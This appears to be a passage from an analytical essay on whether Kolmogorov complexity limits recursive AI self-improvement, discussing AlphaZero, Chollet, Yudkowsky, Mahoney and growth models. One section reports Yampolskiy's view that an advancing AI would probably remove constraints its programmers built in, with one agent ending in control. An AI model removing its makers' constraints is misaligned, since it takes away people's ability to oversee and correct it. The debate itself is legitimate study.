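One reply to Anton's argument used AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, to show what Kolmogorov complexity leaves out. AlphaZero after one game against itself and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games have nearly identical complexity, because their source code differs only in the about four characters that give the number of games. But someone who wants a good game of Go now would much prefer the version that has played 10²⁰ games.

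The real training runs were far shorter than 10²⁰ games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaZero little besides the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and trained a separate copy for each game. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position as input, gives each move a probability and estimates the final result. Its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, start out random, so AlphaZero plays badly at first.

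During training, the program chose each move by running 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. Each game ended with a score of −1, 0 or 1, determined by the rules. The program then adjusted the network so that its score estimates moved closer to the actual score and its move probabilities moved closer to the moves that ranked highest in the search. It used the adjusted network to play the next games.

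| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Overtook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs in their games, and AlphaGo Lee was an earlier DeepMind program. The fully trained AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. It had also rediscovered the 12 openings people play most often.

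A full description of the trained chess network needs the code, the rules, a starting value for the random-number generator, and the stopping point, 44 million, which takes 26 bits to write. This assumes that the run is exactly repeatable, which a run on thousands of chips may not be. Small differences in timing can change the order of events, so the real run probably included some physical randomness. The method doesn't depend on that randomness, and an ordinary pseudo-random generator should work just as well.

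AlphaZero, which is closed or could easily have been, went from random play to beating the best chess programs while its complexity hardly changed. In 2008, Mahoney similarly expected his chess-playing agents to become very good as the losers were eliminated. AlphaZero is strong evidence against the capability premise, at least for games. But it isn't an example of recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense, because it never changes its learning algorithm.

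The training used a great deal of compute. DeepMind ran 5,000 chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network, whereas the finished player needed only four in its matches. If all the chips were equally fast, four of them would have taken about 16 months to do the nine hours of chess training. A short program that needs those 16 months has practically the same Kolmogorov complexity as a trained network that can move within a minute.

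### What an environment adds

AlphaZero also had a reliable way to determine who had won each game. After each round of training its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, the new player faced the best one so far and replaced it only if it won by a margin of 55 per cent. AlphaZero dropped these trials and updated a single network continually, but every game still produced a score.

The rules of the game therefore provided the test that Mahoney thought would need a smarter parent. The rules of chess fit inside the computer, so the test requires no outside information.

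Most problems don't come with such rules. An AI that designs a new drug can simulate its effects, but if the simulation leaves out something important about the human body, more simulation won't reveal it, so somebody has to try the drug. By the measure used so far, that trial adds very little information. A pass-or-fail test provides at most one bit, so a thousand tests provide at most as much as 125 characters of text. But their results may be far more useful than a gigabyte of static, because they show which candidates to keep.

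Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would let current systems succeed in areas that have no clean procedure for rating answers.

One LessWrong sceptic of rapid takeoff similarly argued that three days of self-play took a Go program past all human players, but the same method didn't seem to produce competence in richer domains. A reviewer of the post agreed, and thought the obstacle was more than a lack of computing power, because nobody knows how to specify what would count as winning in those domains.

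### From a ceiling to a speed limit

The openness of real systems raises a problem for people who expect a rapid takeoff: if an AI needs observations and experiments to improve, the speed at which it can get them may limit the speed of the takeoff. François Chollet, a software engineer and creator of the Keras neural-network library, argued along these lines in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky responded that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked.

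Chollet argued, without using Kolmogorov complexity, that intelligence always belongs to a larger system of body, environment and culture. Improving the brain alone therefore achieves little, much as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't speed up a factory. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence. A gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing and few intellectual challenges. He wrote that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence."

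He also thought recursive self-improvement was nothing new. Scientists build on earlier science, and better manufacturing robots help make better manufacturing robots. By his account, such systems still improve at a roughly steady pace because something else always limits them. He expected AI to become part of this process without transforming it.

Yudkowsky agreed that getting from general learning ability to skill at a specific problem takes some experience, but denied that it must take a lot. A proof that the amount is more than zero doesn't establish whether learning takes three days or three decades.

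He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of one half. Suppose the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. After 146 heads and 54 tails, the rule gives 147/202, or just under 73 per cent. A predictor with the right figure built in would have done better at the start, but its total advantage over those 200 tosses is less than four bits. The rule would have learned just as readily to predict a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, which the specialised predictor could not do.

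A coin with one unknown number is about the easiest thing to learn, though. A list of phone numbers takes 33 bits per entry however clever the learner is. Yudkowsky shows that a general learner sometimes needs very little experience, so the fact that it needs some doesn't imply that it needs a lot. To predict the speed of a takeoff, we would need to know where medicine, engineering and AI research fall between these two examples, and neither writer offers a way to measure that.

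Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster in a virtual world, where they had computers but could not do new experiments in physics or biology. He allowed that they would have to choose smaller experiments, because their computers would not be any faster. He guessed that their progress might speed up by a factor of 50 instead of 1,000.

The factor of 50 in that guess is possible only if researchers spend no more than about 2 per cent of their time waiting for things that don't speed up. If they spend a tenth of their time waiting, progress speeds up by a factor of about 10, and if they spend half of it waiting, by a factor of two. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on how far researchers can replace slow experiments with quick ones or with thought. A factor of 10 would still be dramatic, and Chollet's examples don't rule it out.

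Yudkowsky's other main example was AlphaGo Zero, which in three days surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. He saw no sharp distinction between learning Go this way and learning to reason or do science, and said that human civilisation had taught itself too, since "we didn't learn from aliens". But civilisation did learn from nature, and people didn't start with nature's rules as AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go. The example shows that a program can do without human teachers, but it is much weaker evidence that a program can do without experiments.

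Yudkowsky thought that any graph of world economic output refuted the claim that progress has historically been steady and linear. He broadly accepted the claim for recent science, but blamed the linear pace on human bureaucracy and didn't expect a single unified AI to have that problem. This is possible, but he gave no evidence for it in the reply.

The LessWrong sceptic later applied the worry about speed to modern AI. Yudkowsky had once pictured an AI reading its own source code and quickly rewriting it, but today's models consist largely of learned parameters that nobody wrote, and making a better one means paying for another training run. A commenter calculated that if each serious candidate cost at least two million dollars to train, and finding a good design took several thousand attempts, the search would cost at least several billion dollars.

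The sceptic also expected slow progress because of a different kind of complexity, computational complexity, which is how much time or memory a problem takes. The sceptic argued that because many interesting problems need exponentially more work as they grow, each further gain in intelligence would require more compute than the last. When others objected that AIs could still become much smarter than people, the sceptic agreed. The argument was meant to show that takeoff would be slow, not that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level.

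One reply was that better tools can matter more than a problem's worst-case difficulty. People are very bad at solving large logic puzzles of a type that probably takes exponential time in general, but they have written programs that solve many of them quickly. Another reply was that brains learn from far less data and use far less energy than current AI systems, so better methods must exist, perhaps outside deep learning.

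### What growth models include

The equations in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contain no term for Kolmogorov complexity. Ord begins with the economics-inspired models that other researchers have used. In a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, as Ord describes it, A stands for the computational efficiency of AI, and AI systems do the research that raises it. The starting equation, from the economist Charles Jones, is

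rate of growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is larger when ideas become harder to find more quickly.

If AI does all the research, labour equals available compute multiplied by efficiency, or L = C × A. With C held constant, A then increases at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2, so each doubling of A makes it grow about 2.3 times as fast, and A would become infinite in a finite time. With the two values swapped, the exponent is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

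Compute appears in this equation as C, and research returns as λ and β. Data and experiments have no terms of their own, though a shortage of either could show up as a low δ or a high β. Ord discusses both as possible ceilings. He notes that even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, and that training data lacks a lot of information, especially about context and tacit knowledge. He also mentions that an AI might struggle with its own growing size or complexity. This is complexity in the everyday sense, and the struggle would be a practical difficulty, not a consequence of the non-increase bound.

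Experiments matter most for what Ord calls generation time, the time needed for one pass through the feedback loop. This ranges from seconds for an AI that redesigns the software surrounding a fixed model, to months for a new way of training models, to decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, and thinks every loop has a minimum generation time.

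He retells a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and the speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year. Now suppose that manufacturing and testing prevent any doubling from taking less than a month. The speed never becomes infinite, but after five doublings it still doubles every month, which is a factor of 4,096 in a year. Even with a minimum time per doubling, there can therefore be a takeoff that most people would call explosive, until some other limit intervenes.

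Ord also distinguishes limits on the absolute speed of improvement, which bend the curve towards a straight line, from limits on percentage growth, which bend it towards an exponential. With data, we would expect a straight line if a system's progress depends on observations that arrive at a fixed rate. But if each advance also lets the system build more sensors and laboratories, progress could remain exponential for a while. We can't tell from the non-increase bound which of these is more realistic.

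### Assuming endless novelty

Kolmogorov complexity returned in October 2026 in a preprint, mostly by employees of the company GaiaLogic. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, consider a mind that keeps replacing its system of concepts and rules with a new one. They call the successive systems F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, and write Hₙ for the whole history up to Fₙ. Their key assumption, persistent algorithmic novelty, is that at every step

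K(Fₙ₊₁ | Hₙ) ≥ c + γ log₂ n

The left-hand side is the length of the shortest program that outputs the next system given the whole history as input. On the right, c and γ are positive constants. The logarithm simplifies the proof, and a weaker version of the assumption omits it. Roughly, even someone who knows the whole history needs at least c more bits to describe the next system.

The complexity of the history therefore grows by at least c bits per step. But by the logarithmic bound, the history of a closed program can gain only about 2 log₂ n bits, plus a constant, over n steps. If c is one bit, a billion steps require a billion new bits, but a closed program can add only about 60, plus the constant. Hegelich and colleagues conclude that no fixed, closed system can produce such a history.

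The proof is valid, but its assumption already excludes closed systems, because a constant supply of unpredictable bits has to come from outside. The theorem gives no independent reason to believe that intelligence needs this kind of novelty.

The assumption is also a poor guide to capability. Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that a successor may be simpler than its predecessor and that an endless series of successors may not be progress. A repeatable run of AlphaZero would violate the assumption, because the code and a step number determine every network in the series, but the networks still improve greatly. A system that added a page of radio static to itself in every generation could meet the condition on K without improving.

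They list four things that might change in a system that escapes the theorem: its language, its rules, its description of itself, or the information it receives from outside. Only outside information is enough for the system to escape. Denis pointed out in 2008 that if a closed program changes its own language or rules, one fixed program can carry out all the changes. The theorem applies to that fixed program.

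Hegelich and colleagues apply their result to every individual agent because every agent is finite. But a finite agent isn't necessarily closed, since even a thermometer can bring in new bits. The researchers recognize that joining several closed agents together doesn't help, and propose that the agents share an external memory of unlimited size. This would keep the group from running out of possible states and repeating itself. But if the agents are deterministic and nothing else writes to the memory, a short program can still reproduce its entire contents from the starting state and the number of steps. For the memory to hold anything new in the paper's sense, at least one agent has to observe something outside the group.

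## Did either side change its mind?

Few of the best-known people in this debate had made the complexity argument, so few could withdraw it. Mahoney and Anton used it against self-improving AI. Yampolskiy mostly reported it, Legg proved a theorem that others cited to support it, Chollet doubted an intelligence explosion on other grounds, and Yudkowsky rejected the argument in 2008.

Mahoney narrowed the argument from Kolmogorov complexity, but there is no sign that he or Anton ever publicly withdrew it. Yudkowsky came to see self-improvement as less central to a rapid takeoff, for reasons unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity.

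### Mahoney's narrower claim

Two of the arguments Mahoney listed on SL4 in June 2008 did not last in their original form. One was that he knew of no model of self-improvement that didn't work by evolution. By September he had written a "rather trivial" self-improving program.

The other claim, that a machine cannot output a more complex machine, changed more quietly. Mahoney's 2010 paper allows complexity to grow from one program to the next, but only very slowly (logarithmically). He doesn't seem to have announced this as a correction, and it is unclear whether de Blanc's proof prompted it.

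Fifteen years later, in *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) rejected the singularity for a different reason. In the theory he criticises, once people build an AI smarter than themselves, it can build a smarter one still, and do so faster. Mahoney replies that intelligence is "not a point on a line", so there is no single threshold to cross. Computers have long done better than people on some tests, and he had shown that very simple programs can improve themselves.

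He counted the lack of a model against the singularity in 2008 and the existence of very simple models against it in 2025. The later argument has a gap, because an AI doesn't have to beat people on every test to start the feedback loop. Being better at designing AI might be enough.

He still accepts one part of the theory, that people could not control such an AI. He argues that control requires prediction, and that prediction measures intelligence. He made a similar argument in 2007, when he used Legg's theorem to say that an agent can't predict a system more complex than itself. The 2025 essay doesn't mention the non-increase bound, so it neither repeats nor retracts the complexity argument. He doesn't seem to have returned to the question on the AGI list after 2010.

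Information also comes into the essay when Mahoney recalls his 2013 estimate that automating all human labour would cost $1 quadrillion, or roughly $140,000 for each person then alive. Most of the money would go on collecting a billion bits of knowledge from each person, at the speed people can speak or type. At 150 words a minute and about one bit per character, that would take each person about 18,500 hours of talking, or nine years of full-time work.

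This is a limit on open systems, and it concerns cost. Mahoney first asked what a program could do with no outside information, and was now asking what it would cost to supply that information. Language models have since learned a great deal from existing text, which is far cheaper to collect than interviews, but much of what people know about their jobs isn't written down.

### Yampolskiy's warnings

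Yampolskiy later became known for warning that people may be unable to control advanced AI. He was already worried about control in his 2015 survey, which also collected reasons why self-improvement might fail, so his later warnings do not appear to be a reversal.

There, Yampolskiy thought that an AI would probably remove constraints its programmers had built in as it became smarter and more rational. He wanted to know whether anyone could pause its self-improvement, ideally by having it stop at a chosen level and wait for instructions. He expected its source code to be so complex that people might never fully analyse it. He also speculated that self-improvement would end with a single agent in control of everything.

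None of this conflicts with the limits he listed, because an AI can be far below every theoretical limit and still be beyond its makers' control, so we can't tell from his later warnings whether he still thinks Mahoney's O(log n) result implies a "very limited" gain in knowledge.

### Legg's forecast and his theorem

Legg's theorem gave sceptics their best formal support, but Legg expected human-level AI fairly soon. According to TIME, he said in a 2011 interview on LessWrong that there was a 50 per cent chance of it by 2028. He told the magazine that he had first made this prediction more than two decades before speaking to it, which would make the prediction older than the theorem.

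At the end of 2011 Legg left his forecast for human-level AI unchanged. He also expected an impressive early version within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all essentially learnt. Such a system gets much of its information from data, so the non-increase bound does little to limit it. His forecast suggests that he saw no obstacle to human-level AI in his own theorem, though it wasn't a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

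In June 2026, Legg and Hutter were among the fourteen researchers who wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence. They are much less sure about recursive self-improvement, which they say could explode, taper out fairly quickly or do anything in between.

They base their informal idea of intelligence on Legg and Hutter's score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on tasks of lower Kolmogorov complexity. This is much less strict than the worst-case test in Legg's 2006 theorem.

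The choice of test matters for the capability premise. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, and are guaranteed to improve with more compute and running time. Such an algorithm is a fixed program, so its Kolmogorov complexity stays the same as its score rises, apart from the few bits needed to state how long it should run. On this measure, therefore, large gains in capability don't require large gains in complexity. The algorithms are still impractical, and the brute-force versions need rapidly growing compute for each equal step in intelligence.

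They consider evaluation one of the most plausible barriers to self-improvement in practice. The process might stall or go wrong if reliable feedback can't grow as fast as the system. This is a larger version of the testing problem that Mahoney raised on SL4.

Another barrier they discuss is more like the complexity argument. One of the fourteen, Alexander Lerchner, has proposed that AI systems trained mainly on human writing may be confined to human concepts. The researchers think it highly improbable that a modern language model could reason its way to general relativity if its training text were as large as today's but contained only the science known before Newton.

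If they are right, an AI would have to form new concepts from raw observations and test them against the physical world. Its intelligence might then grow no faster than experimental science advances. They add that a large group of AIs might still get much further than any one of them. The example is a thought experiment, but someone could try a version of it by training a model on old texts.

### Anton and Chollet

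Anton's thread was meant to rule out self-improvement in any intelligent program. After *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* appeared, one commenter suspected that he had meant something narrower and suggested waiting for him to clarify. He doesn't seem to have done so in that discussion, and no public retraction is known. He may have changed his mind, kept his view or lost interest.

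Chollet's 2017 essay makes two claims, and he could revise either without the other. He thought that civilisation might eventually build superhuman AI, "developed collectively over centuries". He also thought that such an AI, like any individual person, could not build something greater than itself, because building AI takes the accumulated work of billions of people.

In the reply MIRI published that December, Yudkowsky objected that one system can sometimes outdo a whole civilisation's efforts, as the chess computer Deep Blue had. He also cited a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. He concluded that a thousand brains working together can be worth much less than a thousand times one brain. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so neither example shows that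 a single AI could outdo everyone else at AI research.

This exchange is from 2017, so it can't show what Chollet thinks now. If he came to expect human-level AI within years, he would have to give up his estimate of "centuries", but he could still deny that the AI would improve itself explosively. Neither the estimate nor the denial depends on the non-increase bound.

### Yudkowsky's change of emphasis

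Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for an AI that would start a loop of self-improvement. In his reply to Chollet, he wrote that he would now ask about "capability gain" instead, meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. He considered self-improvement only one part of that question. His example was the recent, very fast progress in computer Go, which had involved nothing he would call a seed AI.

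His view of takeoff changed, but not because of Kolmogorov complexity, and he didn't come to expect slower progress. If a fixed learning algorithm can surpass all human players in three days, a rapid takeoff might not need much self-improvement, and an argument against self-improvement would then not address part of what worried him.

In the same reply, Yudkowsky treated another theorem much as he had treated the non-increase bound. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but thought it irrelevant to our world, where a coin that has landed heads a million times in a row is more likely to land heads than tails on the next toss.

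He also allowed that someone might rebut his argument from AlphaGo Zero, but denied that "any theorem of computer science known to me" settled the matter. He had known about the non-increase bound since at least 2008, so he presumably still thought it left the question open.

Yudkowsky had also worked on a different formal obstacle to self-improvement. Anton asks later in his thread how an AI could know that its successor would be better, and *Contra Anton* recommends a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on a related problem. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's conclusions are trustworthy. If both reason from the same axioms, the AI can't prove this, because a consistent and sufficiently powerful system can't prove that everything it proves is true. This obstacle doesn't depend on the length of either program. Yudkowsky therefore took some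 mathematical limits on self-improvement seriously, though he rejected the one based on complexity.

### Why were there so few reversals?

Hardly anyone disputed the non-increase bound, so nobody had to retract a theorem. Critics mostly disputed the conclusions people drew from it. Whether a better program must be more complex, or whether a real AI counts as closed, depends partly on what someone means by "better" and "self-improving", so people can disagree for years without either side making a mathematical mistake.

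The concessions that did occur fit this explanation. Yudkowsky gave way to Boris on the halting problem, Boris withdrew his own first estimate, and Mahoney conceded a point to Denis about his definitions. Each had made a specific claim that someone could check. But a clear refutation wasn't always enough, since the claim de Blanc refuted in 2008 reappeared in Yampolskiy's survey seven years later.

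It also mattered that critics attacked different premises. Mahoney's definition of self-improvement had made the closure premise true, but other people came to use the term much more broadly. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of recursive self-improvement:

- **Genetic:** AI systems produce better code, chips and designs for the next generation.
- **Memetic:** they produce proofs, tools and other data that save later systems work, or that go into training them. AlphaZero's self-play is an example.
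- **Cooperative:** they divide up work and specialise, then use the resources they save to grow and specialise further.

The human counterparts of the last two are culture and the division of labour. In 2008 Mahoney listed "development of language and culture" and "economic development" among the things that don't count as self-improvement. Under the newer usage, the complexity argument doesn't apply to much of what people call self-improvement. Nobody had to admit an error for the usage to change. This change can't explain Anton's case, though, because he never excluded outside information.

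Some exchanges just stopped, including Anton's and the LessWrong argument about whether a predictor "weighs" a gigabyte. After publishing his essay, Chollet asked on Twitter whether getting only bad arguments and insults in reply confirms that you were right or merely reflects who argues online.

More replies wouldn't necessarily have produced more reversals, however. Mahoney answered his critics on SL4 for months and changed his definitions more than his conclusions. The Infinite Choice Barrier paper's author replied at least seven times on Hacker News without giving up the claim that AGI is mathematically impossible.
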